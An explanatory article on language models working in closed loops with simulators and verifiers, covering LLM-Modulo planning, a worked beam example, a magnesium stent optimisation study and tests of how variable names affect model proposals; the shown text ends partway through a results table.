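# Language models in closed loops with simulators and experiments: when verifier feedback puts domain knowledge to use

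## What is a closed loop between a language model and a verifier?

A closed loop between a language model and a verifier is a way to solve design, planning and tuning problems by repeatedly proposing and testing candidates. The model proposes a candidate, such as the dimensions of a machine part, a plan for a robot or the settings of a simulator. The verifier, which is a separate program or a physical experiment, evaluates it. The model reads the result and proposes again. Engineers and scientists now run such loops on medical implants, building energy systems, chips and laboratory work. Most of the published evidence dates from 2026.

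Language models learn a great deal of engineering and science in training, but their proposals aren't guaranteed to work in a particular case. A simulator can test a given candidate fairly reliably, but it doesn't propose any. A closed loop feeds the simulator's results back to the model in the hope that they will help it put its knowledge to use. How much they help seems to depend a lot on what information the model and simulator exchange.

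### The parts, and one cycle

The *planner* is the language model, which reads the task and past results and proposes the next candidate. The *verifier* is the simulator, rule checker or experiment that evaluates the candidate independently of the planner. The *harness* is ordinary software that passes candidates to the verifier, returns the results and enforces the rules. The *environment description* is a structured text or file that lists what exists, what the planner may change, and the units, limits and goals. The *evaluation budget* is the number of simulations or experiments that the method may use. The loop is *closed* when the planner reads the verifier's results and proposes again, and *open* when it proposes without seeing any results.

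Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti (2026), in *AutoEnergyDesign*, describe a harness plain enough to follow step by step. The task is to choose and size a building's energy equipment from eight technologies so that the total cost over 25 years is as low as possible. Each candidate takes a simulation of a full year. One cycle goes like this:

1. The planner reads the files that hold the current state of the search and records how the previous experiment turned out.
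2. It writes its next decision into a log, then edits a configuration file.
3. It issues the command that starts the simulator. Before the simulator runs, a script in the harness checks the file: are all values in range, do they fall on the permitted steps, is there at least one source of heat? If not, the script blocks the run, and the mistake uses up none of the budget.
4. The simulator returns the cost, split into equipment, operation, electricity and gas, along with any demand for power, heat or cooling that the design failed to meet.
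5. A second script compares the design with the one it replaced. If the change did not help, the script restores the old configuration.
6. The harness writes a verdict (kept, worse, infeasible, out of range or crashed) into a status file, and the planner starts again at step 1.

Every fourth experiment, the planner also rewrites a note to itself about what it has learned. Buonanno and colleagues keep such notes apart from the files the harness writes, because the harness's records are reliable but the planner's reasoning may be wrong.

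The same caution explains why a script decides which design to keep. Buonanno and colleagues point to an earlier study of logistics hub capacities by Liu and Dong, in which the language model made that decision itself. In one iteration, it discarded a solution that was better under the true cost model.

Research groups have different valid ways of counting an evaluation budget, so "15 evaluations" in one paper may not equal 15 in another. The energy harness simulates a default design and then allows 50 further experiments. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, gave a planner 15 simulations to improve a stent (a small metal mesh tube that holds an artery open), including one for the starting design, so the planner could test 14 designs of its own. It could also check design files against the geometric rules as often as it liked, without those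 checks counting toward the 15.

The stent study's verifier is a finite-element simulation, a standard tool in mechanical engineering. The program divides a part into many small pieces, sets up equations for how each piece deforms under force, and solves them together to get displacements, stresses and strains throughout the part. When the metal bends permanently or surfaces touch, the program has to apply the load in small steps and solve again at each one, which is partly why a single stent simulation took about two hours.

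### A beam, a law and a missing number

A simple example is a cantilever, a beam with one end fixed in a wall and a load on the other. The beam is 50 mm wide, and its free end may sink by at most 5 mm. The planner should find the smallest depth, or vertical thickness, that meets this limit, because a deeper beam uses more material. The environment description does not include the load. The planner tries a depth of 30 mm, and the simulator returns a deflection of 7.4 mm.

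For a slender elastic beam that bends only a little, textbooks give the deflection at the free end as

$$\delta = \frac{4PL^3}{E\,b\,h^3},$$

where $P$ is the load, $L$ the length, $E$ the stiffness of the material, $b$ the width and $h$ the depth. Everything except $h$ stays the same from one candidate to the next, so the formula shrinks to $\delta = K/h^3$ with a single unknown constant $K$. One reading is enough to fix it: $K = 7.4 \times 30^3$, or about 199,800. The depth that gives exactly 5 mm is then

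$$h = 30 \times \left(\frac{7.4}{5}\right)^{1/3} \approx 34.2 \text{ mm}.$$

A second simulation at 34.2 mm confirms it, and the search ends after two evaluations. The planner can do this without the value of the load because $K$ includes the effects of the load, the length and the material.

Now suppose the verifier returns only "pass" or "fail". The first result is a fail, which shows only that the beam must be deeper than 30 mm. A sensible planner might set an upper limit of 60 mm and keep halving the interval: 45 mm passes, 37.5 passes, 33.75 fails, 35.6 passes, 34.7 passes, 34.2 passes. That takes six more simulations, where one was enough before. The planner still had the cube law but no measurement to apply it to, so it had to rely on orderly trial and error.

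The planner can also lack the knowledge. A planner that gets the 7.4 mm reading but assumes that doubling the depth halves the deflection will propose a depth of 44.4 mm. That design passes but uses about 30% more material than necessary. The next reading would show the mistake, because the simulator would return about 2.3 mm where the planner expected 5 mm, but a bare "pass" would not.

This is what "unlocking domain knowledge" means. The planner learned the law in training but can't use it in an open loop because it lacks one constant. The verifier supplies the constant, and the proposal improves. Using the term requires a controlled comparison, though, because a planner can also improve its proposal by guessing. A planner that ignores the reading and tries the next round number, 35 mm, also passes, with a deflection of about 4.7 mm. To distinguish use of the law from guessing, someone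 has to rerun the loop with the reading withheld, or with the physical names removed, and see whether the proposals get worse.

Real loops produce messages much like the beam's reading. In the structural design loop of *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (2026), a finite-element analysis and a building-code check evaluate each structure. One message reads "deflection exceeds the limit by 21%", followed by advice to increase the section height or use a stronger grade of material. The advice doesn't include how much height to add, but for a solid rectangular beam, the cube law shows that an increase of about 6.6% would remove the 21% excess.

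### What changes after each result

Nothing inside the language model changed while it sized the beam. The second proposal differed from the first because the text in front of the model had grown by a line. A *numerical optimiser*, an algorithm that chooses the next candidate from numbers alone, works the other way round, and Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, put both into one notation. Write $x_k$ for the $k$-th candidate and $y_k$ for the result that comes back. The optimiser keeps a set of internal parameters $\theta_k$, and the next candidate depends on them alone:

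$$x_{k+1} = q(\theta_k).$$

Once the result is in, a fixed rule $U$ updates the parameters:

$$\theta_{k+1} = U(\theta_k, x_{k+1}, y_{k+1}).$$

At the start, $\theta_0$ holds no information about the task. For a language model, $\theta$ stands for the weights, which stay frozen and so carry no step number. The results go into a context $c_k$, which the model reads when it proposes:

$$x_{k+1} = q(\theta, c_k).$$

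The harness then works the new candidate and its result into the context:

$$c_{k+1} = \pi(c_k, x_{k+1}, y_{k+1}).$$

Here $q$ is the step that produces a candidate, and $\pi$ is the part of the harness that determines what the next prompt contains. The model's knowledge from training is all in $\theta$, while $c_k$ holds whatever it learns about the particular beam or building.

The equations simplify practice slightly. A survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, defines an agent as a rule that maps the full history of observations, actions and rewards to a *probability distribution* over next actions. This is closer to how language models behave, because the same context can yield different candidates on different runs, so a loop can make progress by luck. Also, $c_k$ need not be the full history, because a harness may summarise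 or drop old results.

Redko and colleagues conclude that feedback "can change what the model sees but not how the model reads it". This is true of the weights, but it is probably too strong as a description of the whole loop. The planner in the beam example fitted a task-specific quantity, $K$, and kept the value in its context, where later proposals could use it. A planner with a programming tool can also fit a whole curve to its results (the stent planner wrote its own analysis code in a similar way). The frozen weights do determine which laws and habits the model can apply to a new number.

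Three numerical optimisers serve as the usual points of comparison.

*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model that is quick to evaluate, called the surrogate, to the results so far. The surrogate predicts a value for each untested candidate, with an uncertainty. A formula called the acquisition function combines the two into a score for how useful testing that candidate would be, and the algorithm tests the candidate with the highest score. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, recommends the method for problems with fewer than about 20 variables in which each evaluation takes minutes or hours.

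The *tree-structured Parzen estimator*, or TPE, is a variant that models where good results cluster. It splits the past candidates into a better group and a worse group; with 40 results and a cut at the top 15%, the better group has six members. It then estimates the density of each group across the search space, draws new candidates from the better group's density, and evaluates the one with the highest ratio of better-group density to worse-group density. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, notes that TPE therefore tends to search close to candidates that have already worked. TPE can also handle variables that exist only under certain conditions, such as battery size in a design that may have no battery.

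*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution. It moves the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the best candidates, then adjusts the size and shape so that the distribution stretches along promising directions. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes the setting as a black box, in which the only information about the problem is the values of the candidates tried so far.

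None of these methods starts with the cube law, so each would have to reconstruct the relevant part of the curve from several deflection readings. Hansen points out that a person can build in some of this knowledge by how they formulate the problem. For example, an engineer who supplies the logarithms of depth and deflection turns the cube law into a straight line. The language model's advantage, where it has one, is that nobody needs to do this by hand. If its training included no relevant law, the model can do worse than these methods, and Redko and colleagues found that models then tend to search greedily around their best point so far.

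### Where the idea came from

The best-known early statement of the architecture is the LLM-Modulo framework, which Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed for planning problems in *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). Planning problems, such as restacking blocks or routing parcels, require a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The researchers contributed a general scheme and an argument for it. They did not claim to have invented generate-and-test with language models, and named the mathematical search system FunSearch as earlier work in the same spirit.

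The argument was that language models can neither plan reliably nor check their own plans, but are useful as broad, approximate sources of knowledge. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. In graph colouring, neighbouring points of a network must get different colours. Letting GPT-4 criticise its own answers to these problems made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended on a wrong one.

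The framework therefore moves the checking outside the model. The model guesses a plan, a bank of critics examines it, and a controller merges their objections into the next prompt. The objections can range from a simple rejection to a full list of errors, and some critics may suggest repairs. The loop ends when every critic responsible for correctness accepts the plan. If those critics are *sound*, meaning that they never accept a candidate that breaks the stated requirements, every plan they accept meets those requirements. Whether the loop finds such a plan still depends on the model's guesses. Simulators may also serve as critics, but someone has to write them.

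The first evaluations used VAL, a program that checks plans against a formal description of the actions. With its feedback, models solved 82% of problems in Blocks World, a block-stacking puzzle, within 15 rounds, and 70% in a logistics domain. They solved about 10% on a version of Blocks World with obscured names, which Kambhampati and colleagues attributed to the model's difficulty in producing plausible candidates. On a travel-planning benchmark, where the best prompting methods got GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.7%, automated critics raised performance about sixfold within ten rounds. Repeated guessing against a sound checker can produce large gains like these even when the model makes little use of the criticism.

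Newer results have weakened the premise about planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and gave language models one attempt at each, with no tools or feedback. GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the strongest classical planning algorithm solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, including 31 of 45 in Blocks World. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised Blocks World from the structure of the task, so some memory of similar tasks may have helped. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that on larger block-stacking tasks, Gemini 3.0 often found plans of the optimal length where LAMA, a standard classical algorithm,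 found longer ones, up to a size at which the model began to fail intermittently.

The case for an outside verifier still holds, partly because models still fail at some planning tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 tasks without a valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues relied on VAL to tell which plans were valid. (The classical algorithms typically solve their tasks within seconds on one processor core, using a tiny fraction of the energy.) The better reason comes from engineering, where the prompt may lack information the model needs. A formal planning task contains, at least in principle, everything needed to solve it, so a strong enough model can do without feedback. The prompt for the beam problem didn't include the load, and the model couldn't have worked it out through better planning.

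The verifiers have also changed. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) uses a robot planning system that handles both the order of the actions and the continuous movements behind them, and the model tries again after a failure. The loops of 2026 add finite-element solvers, building codes, year-long energy simulations, and compilers and timing tools for code. Most of these loops have no natural stopping point. A planning search can stop at the first valid plan, but a building can usually be made a little cheaper, so the energy loop runs until it has used all 50 experiments. Soundness is also weaker. VAL checks plans exactly against the actions as someone has described them, while a finite-element model only approximates the part. Its acceptance covers only the loads, materials and failure modes that an engineer included.

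## How does such a loop run on a real engineering part?

In November 2026, Starostina and colleagues published a loop for the magnesium stent mentioned above. The stent has about 1,650 adjustable values and no formula that covers them, whereas the beam had one unknown dimension and a textbook formula. Within its limit of 15 simulations, the planner lowered the strain in the stent's most heavily bent regions by 32%.

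The planner was GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. According to Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), OpenAI designed it to work directly inside software such as FreeCAD, a program for drawing solid parts. In the stent loop, however, the planner only writes a short text file. The harness draws the part in FreeCAD, divides it into elements, runs the finite-element solver and computes the score.

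### The stent, the score and the limits

A doctor brings a stent into a narrowed vessel on a deflated balloon, then inflates the balloon to push the stent open. This stent starts as a magnesium tube 16 mm across. A laser cuts the tube into five rings of zigzag struts, with eight short links between the rings. Each ring has twelve bends, called crowns. A crimping tool squeezes the stent to about 10 mm to fit tightly on the balloon, and the balloon later expands it to about 23 mm. Most of the permanent deformation happens in the crowns. Magnesium dissolves in the body over time, but it tolerates much less deformation than the metals in permanent stents, so the strain in the crowns largely determines whether the stent expands without breaking.

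The loop used a simplified simulation that leaves out the crimping. A rigid cylinder expands the stent from its original size and then withdraws, and the stent springs back a little. The metal's properties come from a tensile test in *SMART-RIm*, a public dataset by Steglich, Bohlen and Wiese.

The simulation returns a plastic strain, which measures permanent deformation, for each of about 37,000 elements. The harness averages the five highest values in each crown. That gives 60 crown strains, $s_1$ to $s_{60}$, and the score is

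$$Q = \text{the 90th percentile of } \{s_1, \dots, s_{60}\}.$$

Only six crowns have a strain above $Q$. The original design has a $Q$ of 0.1604, or about 16% strain. Starostina and colleagues use $Q$ instead of the single highest strain, which depends heavily on the mesh and is also affected by three support points that hold the simulated stent in place and put an artificial load on the six crowns next to them. The planner can lower $Q$ only by bringing all but six crowns below the new level.

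It could also lower the strain by making a worse stent, for example one that springs back further. A design therefore counts only if it meets these limits:

- The inner diameter after springback is at least 21.249 mm.
- The stent gets shorter by at most 1.3605 mm as it expands.
- It contains at most 229.19 mm³ of metal.
- It is at most 41 mm long before expansion.

The first three limits are the original's values, with a small allowance on the diameter and the shortening, so the planner started with almost no margin.

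### What the planner writes and reads

A design file has entries at three levels. Shared settings apply to the whole stent: the width of the struts, how much they narrow at the tip of each crown, the length of the straight legs between crowns, the spacing of the rings and the dimensions of the links. Each crown can then have its own width and tip narrowing, and can move along the stent's axis. Each link has three values of its own. At the finest level, the planner can put up to six smooth bumps on the edges of each crown. A bump moves the edge by

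$$a\,(1 - t^2)^3, \qquad t = \frac{\varphi - \varphi_c}{\Delta},$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle from the crown's tip, $\varphi_c$ the centre of the bump, $\Delta$ its half-width and $a$ its height. At the centre, $t$ is 0 and the edge moves by the full amount $a$. At either end, $t$ is 1 or −1 and the edge runs smoothly back into its old line. A negative $a$ removes metal.

The bumps account for most of the 1,650 values. Each bump has four values (edge, centre, half-width and height), so a crown with six bumps and three other values has $3 + 6 \times 4 = 27$, and 60 crowns have 1,620. The links add 24 and the shared settings add nine. The planner can leave crowns out of the file, and those crowns take the shared values. The file for the original design contains four numbers.

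Before a simulation, the harness checks the design without using up a simulation run. It applies the geometric rules (for example, no part of a crown may be narrower than 0.57 mm), builds the solid in FreeCAD and returns its volume and other measures. The planner was allowed 60 checks and used 14, one for each design it simulated. It probably needed so few because it could also read the design code and run the same rules in its own programs.

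After a simulation, the planner receives the score, each limit with its margin, and a table of strains by crown, link and ring. The table uses the same names as the design file, including each crown's ring number and angle around the tube, so when the crown in ring 2 at 210 degrees shows a high strain, the planner can match it to the entry to edit. The planner also has a sandbox, an isolated computer with Python, which holds the recorded values for every element at every saved stage of the expansion. There it can write its own analysis code and view the plots it draws.

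The planner submits designs in rounds of one to three. For each design, it must give its reasons and predict $Q$, the inner diameter, the shortening, the highest crown strain and the three most strained crowns. The harness returns all results of a round together, with each prediction next to the actual value. Submitting several designs at once lets the planner compare different ideas before committing to one.

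### The clean run

Starostina and colleagues first ran the planner on the stent in a series of pilot sessions, while they were still building the loop. They then did a clean run with the finished loop, in which they gave the planner nothing from the pilot sessions. The opening message contained the problem and the original design's results, but no hints about what might work.

The planner first ran five Python programs on the original design's results, looked at one plot and checked three files. It then submitted three different ideas:

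- *Long legs.* Longer straight sections mean that each crown has to rotate less for the stent to reach the same diameter. The planner made the struts thinner to stay within the metal limit.
- *Less taper.* In the original, the tip of each crown is almost a fifth narrower than the struts, so the bending concentrates there. The planner widened the tips and shortened the legs.
- *Redistributed metal.* The planner used bumps to add metal where the strain was high and remove it from the shoulders on either side, so that the bending would spread out.

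| Design | Predicted $Q$ | Simulated $Q$ | Inner diameter (at least 21.249 mm) | Shortening (at most 1.36 mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.1604 | 21.259 | 1.33 |
| Long legs | 0.146 | 0.1359 | 21.185 | 1.15 |
| Less taper | 0.148 | 0.1667 | 21.296 | 1.43 |
| Redistributed metal | 0.141 | 0.1212 | 21.272 | 1.44 |
| Best design of the run | – | 0.1085 | 21.252 | 1.20 |

The planner predicted that the taper would help, but it made the strain 4% worse. Redistributing the metal worked better than predicted and cut $Q$ by 24%. All three designs broke a limit. The planner had predicted that the long-legged design would be too narrow, but submitted it anyway to measure the trade-off.

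The measurements were useful because two of the designs failed in opposite ways. The design with long legs was too narrow but shortened less than the limit allowed, while the redistributed design was slightly wider than required but shortened too much. Lengthening the legs of the redistributed design somewhat should therefore bring the shortening within its limit and lower the strain further, while giving up some diameter. The planner did this in the middle rounds, lengthening the legs first by 13% and then by 21%. In its final summary it wrote that "longer legs reduced strain but consumed recoil-diameter margin". Its thirteenth design reached a $Q$ of 0.1085 and met every limit.

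Three quarters of the total gain came from the first round, but the redistributed design it produced shortens by more than the planner's instructions allow. The design is valid only under the looser limit of 1.53 mm, which Starostina and colleagues use to compare methods because rebuilding and remeshing the same design can change its measured shortening by up to 0.17 mm. The later rounds lowered $Q$ by another eight percentage points and brought the design within the planner's limit.

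The 32% gain is about 13 times the 0.004 threshold below which the researchers treat score differences as noise. When they rebuilt four designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner, which should make no difference, the scores moved by at most 0.003. The best design scored 0.1088 when they rebuilt it. It is within the diameter limit by only 0.003 mm, less than the typical scatter between rebuilds, but the rebuilt version passed too.

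The model calls cost US$19.44. Only US$1.81 of that was for the planner's output, which was small because the planner wrote short programs to generate its files. The rest was for rereading the conversation, which grew with each round. The run took 35 hours from the first simulation to the last, and almost all of that time was spent on simulation.

The search was smaller than "about 1,650 values" suggests. The planner set up to about 1,200 values in a design, but it usually used only two or three crown shapes and copied each one to a whole family of crowns. Counting each shape once, such a design has 27 to 40 values. A numerical optimiser could handle that many, though 15 simulations would still be very few. Someone would first have to decide which crowns should share a shape and where the bumps should go, and in this run the planner made those decisions itself.

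The planner's predictions improved over the rounds. In the first round they missed $Q$ by 0.010 to 0.020, and from the fourth round on by at most 0.0035. The errors in predicted diameter fell from between 0.03 and 0.045 mm to at most 0.005 mm. This is some evidence that the planner was learning how the stent responds, but later designs also differed less from ones it had already simulated, which makes any forecast easier. In the last two rounds no crown edge moved by more than 0.04 mm, and a forecast of "no change" would have done about as well. The predictions also stayed a little optimistic, with every predicted $Q$ after the first round lower than the result.

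It is unknown how much of this would repeat. Only GPT-6 Astra has run on the stent, while other models ran on two smaller problems in the same paper, a plate with a hole and a single crown. The pilot sessions reached a 26% reduction, but they used an unfinished loop, so they aren't a repeat of the same experiment.

### A test in a fuller simulation

A loop that optimises against a simplified simulation may exploit the simplifications. The natural test is a held-out check, an evaluation that the loop could not optimise against. Steglich and Besson had already built a much more detailed model of this stent, covering crimping, release, expansion and final release. Unlike the reduced simulation, it accounts for magnesium behaving differently in tension and compression, and for the damage that accumulates as small voids grow inside the metal. These effects matter because crimping bends the crowns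 one way and expansion bends them back. One run of the detailed model takes 17 to 39 hours.

Steglich ran the original and one of the planner's pilot designs through this model. The pilot design had lowered $Q$ by 25% in the reduced simulation. After full deployment, the 90th percentile of its crown strains was 14% lower than the original's, and the maximum was 24% lower. The model measures damage as porosity, the share of the metal's volume taken up by voids. At full expansion, the highest porosity was 1.2%, compared with 3.4% in the original. The pilot design expanded to 16.1 mm in diameter before its porosity reached the level at which voids start to merge, compared with 15.2 mm for the original.

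Slightly more than half of the strain reduction carried over to a simulation with different physics and a different magnesium alloy. That is a decent result for a design optimised only for expansion. Other measures got worse. The pilot design spread the strain over more metal, and 8.6% of the stent passed the merging threshold, against 7.0% of the original. It needed about 16% more force to crimp, and at full crimp the tips of facing crowns touched. The planner's score did not include crimping, so it did not penalise either problem. Nobody has tested the better design from the clean run in the full model.

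### Tosca from two starting points

Bayesian optimisation and similar methods can't search 1,650 values with 15 simulations. Starostina and colleagues therefore compared the planner with Tosca, a commercial shape optimiser that engineers use on parts of this complexity. Tosca calculates a new position for each node on the surface of the mesh separately, as *Models for Shape Optimization* in the Tosca Structure documentation explains. The stent has about 17,600 such nodes, and Tosca works on these rather than on dimensions such as leg length or crown width. After each simulation, it shifts the nodes slightly to reduce stress where it is highest, then simulates again.

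Starting from the original design, Tosca lowered $Q$ by 10% at its third simulation. The resulting design is valid only because of the 0.03 mm allowance in the shortening limit. Tosca did not improve $Q$ any further, although its own target, the peak stress on the surfaces it was allowed to move, kept falling and ended 39% below its starting value. The volume of metal was held constant. An Abaqus tutorial on a connecting rod, *Application description*, uses a similar set-up. The rod is elastic, so lowering its stress lowers its strain in proportion. The stent's metal has yielded, and the simulation holds stress constant above a strain of 0.1766, where the tensile data end, so stress no longer rises as the strain gets worse. Strain built up in small patches around the links and supports that Tosca was not allowed to change, and reached 0.47 in the worst element.

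Tosca did much better when it started from a different design. In the pilot sessions, the planner had proposed a quick fix in a single call, which was to make the struts a uniform 0.86 mm with no narrowing at the tips. This lowered $Q$ by 7.5%. Starting from that design, Tosca lowered $Q$ by a further 14% within four simulations and then held that level. The further reduction was 12% when the design was rebuilt on a fresh mesh. Together, the quick fix and Tosca brought $Q$ to 20% below the original, compared with 32% below for the planner in the clean run.

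The second comparison is more informative. *General Information* in the Tosca Structure documentation recommends shape optimisation mostly for the end of the design process, when the layout is largely fixed and only minor changes are allowed. The original stent needed different proportions, so it was a poor starting point for Tosca. The planner also had direct access to the score and the limits, while Tosca had only the volume limit and a stand-in for the score. Starostina and colleagues tried two Tosca set-ups closer to the real score, but neither produced a design that beat the original in the simulations they ran. They don't claim that Tosca can't optimise this stent, and they think an expert might well succeed with a different set-up.

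Tosca's successful run also supports the planner's design. Tosca added metal in nearly the same places as the planner had in the pilot sessions, and the two patterns of crown width had a correlation of 0.96. Tosca is a stress-driven algorithm and the planner is a language model, so their agreement suggests that both designs reflect how this stent actually bends.

### Where the planner's ideas came from

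The planner's ideas could have come from its training, the simulation results or both. Starostina and colleagues ran two controls to distinguish these possibilities.

The first control repeated the single call that had produced the quick fix, but with an anonymised description. This kept all the numbers but replaced the physical terms with neutral names such as "p1" to "p7" and "fixed points", so nothing identified the part as a stent. The planner proposed moving a link away from a crown next to one of the supports. The strain there was high only because of the support, so the change gave no improvement, and the stent shortened by 66% more. Given the physical terms, a planner can recognise this strain as an artefact of the simulation, but the numbers alone make the crown look like the place to fix.

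In another variant, the planner still had the physical description but not the table of crown strains. It proposed the same kind of change as before, but about half as large. Repeating the original call gave the same core change. The direction of the first move therefore seems to have come from prior knowledge, and the crown results may have helped set its size. However, each variant was a single call without tools, so one unlucky answer could account for the anonymised result. The control also doesn't show whether an anonymised planner would notice its mistake if it had 14 simulations.

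The clean run's best idea could plausibly have come from prior knowledge too. A review, *Development and Future Trends of Protective Strategies for Magnesium Alloy Vascular Stents*, describes a much earlier magnesium stent optimisation by Wu and colleagues that moved metal from the straight sections to the curved ones, which lowered the peak strain during expansion by 14%. Such designs may well have been in the planner's training data.

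The second control was a shuffled-feedback test on the clean run. The researchers replayed the conversation up to the results of a given round, then let the planner continue twice with the real results and twice with results swapped between crowns of the same kind. They also swapped the detailed data in the sandbox, so everything looked plausible but the most strained crowns were in the wrong places. They did this at two points in the run, for eight continuations in total. Each ended with the planner's next designs, which the harness built but did not simulate.

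After the first round, the planner's predictions followed the results it had been shown, whether real or shuffled. With shuffled results, it made 18 picks for the most strained crowns across its six designs. Fourteen were among the five worst crowns in the shuffled table, and only one was among the five that were really the worst. With real results, 12 of 18 picks were among the real worst five. The designs did not depend on the shuffle at this stage, as the researchers had predicted, because the planner was correcting a violation of the shortening limit, which shuffling the crowns does not affect.

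They repeated the test just before the run's best design, when the planner was correcting individual crowns. With real results, both continuations targeted the most strained crowns. One widened crowns according to their strain, and the other lengthened three of the five most strained. With shuffled results, neither continuation targeted the crowns that were actually most strained, but the planner didn't simply target the ones that falsely appeared most strained either. Its main reinforcement in those continuations was a change to the shared settings, and the control doesn't show why.

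The planner clearly used some of the crown results, but it is much less clear whether this improved the stent. Nobody simulated the shuffled designs, so they have no $Q$ values to compare. In the clean run, the crown-by-crown feedback had its most visible effect in the last two rounds, when the planner corrected single crowns. By then there was almost no room for improvement, and the changes were too small to move $Q$ beyond the noise. The middle of the run, when the planner traded shortening against diameter, is probably better evidence that feedback helped, but neither control tests that directly.

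### What people had to build first

The planner could change only what the design file allowed, and people wrote the code behind the file. Starostina and colleagues also wrote the simulation set-up, the results table, and the score and its limits. They say the list of adjustable values took the most work, and every new part needs its own list.

The planner influenced that list. At the end of each session, it had to name the changes it would have made but couldn't express. In the pilot sessions, it started with a few shared settings and then edited single crowns. It then named "localized, smoothly blended shoulder reinforcement", and the researchers added the bumps. The clean run had the bumps from the first call, and the design that brought three quarters of the gain was built from them. The planner in the clean run had no information from the pilot sessions, but it benefited from them because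 someone had already worked out what kind of change this stent needed. The US$19 excludes this preparation, which took about US$29 in model calls, plus researchers' time that presumably cost far more.

The list was still incomplete at the end. Each leg takes its width from its crown, so the planner could not combine thin legs with thick crowns. Tosca, which moves nodes freely, had thinned every leg by about a quarter of a millimetre and moved that metal to the crowns. The planner's first request when the clean run ended was for independent leg widths.

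## How should the environment be described to the model?

As the stent's design file showed, an environment description sets the space the planner searches, and shared names let the planner match results to the entries it can change. The wording also affects what the planner recalls from training. In controlled tests, accurate names and domain statements saved many evaluations when results were scarce, but vague or wrong statements were sometimes worse than giving no statements.

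### What goes into the description

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDSE*, put the whole description into ordinary files. Their main task comes from chip design. The planner chooses the processing array and memory sizes of an accelerator chip, and decides how to split the layers of a neural network across them. A simulator returns the energy and time each layer needs, and the goal is to make their product as small as possible. The planner reads:

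- a brief with the goal, the background, the budget and the expected way of working
- a list of every field it may set, with valid ranges and constraints
- a workload file with the dimensions of the network layer
- a hardware file with fixed values or search limits
- a log of all results so far, and its own notes

To move the loop to another simulator, a person writes a new list of fields and a new evaluation script.

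Stating which way a parameter pushes the result also helps. *Calibration* means adjusting a simulator's uncertain parameters until its outputs match known data. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026), one entry for a cancer model describes a parameter as the probability that a pre-cancerous lesion regresses, and adds that lower values raise the simulated number of cancers. If that number is too low, the planner can use this entry to lower the parameter on its first try.

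Units matter most before the first result. A planner given a beam's material, length and load in proper units can estimate a sensible first depth instead of picking one more or less arbitrarily.

### One comparison, with and without names

Han, Lee and Lee (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, wrote named and anonymised prompts for the same battery problem. Here are two designs from it, without the two particle sizes that the full description also lists:

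| Named description | Anonymised | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative-electrode thickness (relative to reference) | x1 | 0.98 | 1.13 |
| Positive-electrode thickness (relative to reference) | x2 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Separator thickness (relative to reference) | x3 | 1.01 | 0.86 |
| Negative-electrode porosity | x4 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Positive-electrode porosity | x5 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Simulated energy density, moderate use (Wh/L) | response 1 | 883.8 | 1127.6 |
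| Simulated energy density, demanding use (Wh/L) | response 2 | 775.3 | 931.9 |

The energy densities come from a fast simulation that leaves out how the electrolyte's concentration varies through the cell. The language model has to pick which design needs the more positive correction, beyond a scale factor common to all designs. With the names, it reasoned that A has more porous electrodes and a thinner negative electrode, so the missing effect is weaker there, and it chose A. This matched the slower simulation, which gave remaining corrections of +70.7 Wh/L for A and −152.6 Wh/L for B.

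The anonymised columns give no reason to prefer either design. Four language models each answered 24 questions of this kind in anonymised form, and all four declined to choose every time. (The prompt did encourage them to declare a tie when the numbers didn't justify an order.)

### How much names save

Wang and colleagues ran their chip loop twice on one layer of ResNet50, an image-recognition network. The planner received physical names and units in one run and only numbered integer fields in the other. Both runs ended with nearly the same energy–time product, 7.70 and 7.79, but the run with names took 29 simulator calls and the anonymised one took 71. On this layer, the names mainly made the search faster.

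The anonymised planner still came within 1% of DOSA, a specialised optimiser. Wang and colleagues attribute about 1,125 simulator calls to DOSA. Nearly all of those calls are its share of the data for training its predictor, and the search itself needs only seven calls. The comparison with DOSA therefore depends heavily on whether that training data already exists. The comparison between the two planners doesn't depend on this, but it covers a single layer, and a planner's results vary by chance from run to run.

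The stent study's one anonymised call also suggests that meaningful names help the model. So does one puzzle from *ALBI* (2026), a loop in which a language model proposes logical rules and a program tests them against examples. On that puzzle, the model needed four iterations and two rules with meaningful names, and 11 iterations and seven rules without them.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much broader evidence in *Variable names provide priors*, though on prediction rather than design. They gave five language models a few rows from each of 20 scientific datasets, asked them to predict a quantity for new rows, and scored the predictions by $R^2$. This score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average every time, and negative for worse ones.

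With five example rows, the correct names raised the median $R^2$ by 0.34 over the same numbers without names. With 100 rows the gain was only 0.04, because the rows were enough to infer most of the relationship. With no rows, the models did badly even with names, with a median $R^2$ of −0.34. This fits the beam example, where the planner had the law but still needed a measurement.

To find out what the names contributed, the researchers altered them while keeping five example rows:

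| What the model saw | Gain in $R^2$ over no names |
|---|---|
| Correct names, original values | 0.34 |
| Correct names, rescaled values | 0.23 |
| The dataset's own names on the wrong columns | 0.05 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.06 |

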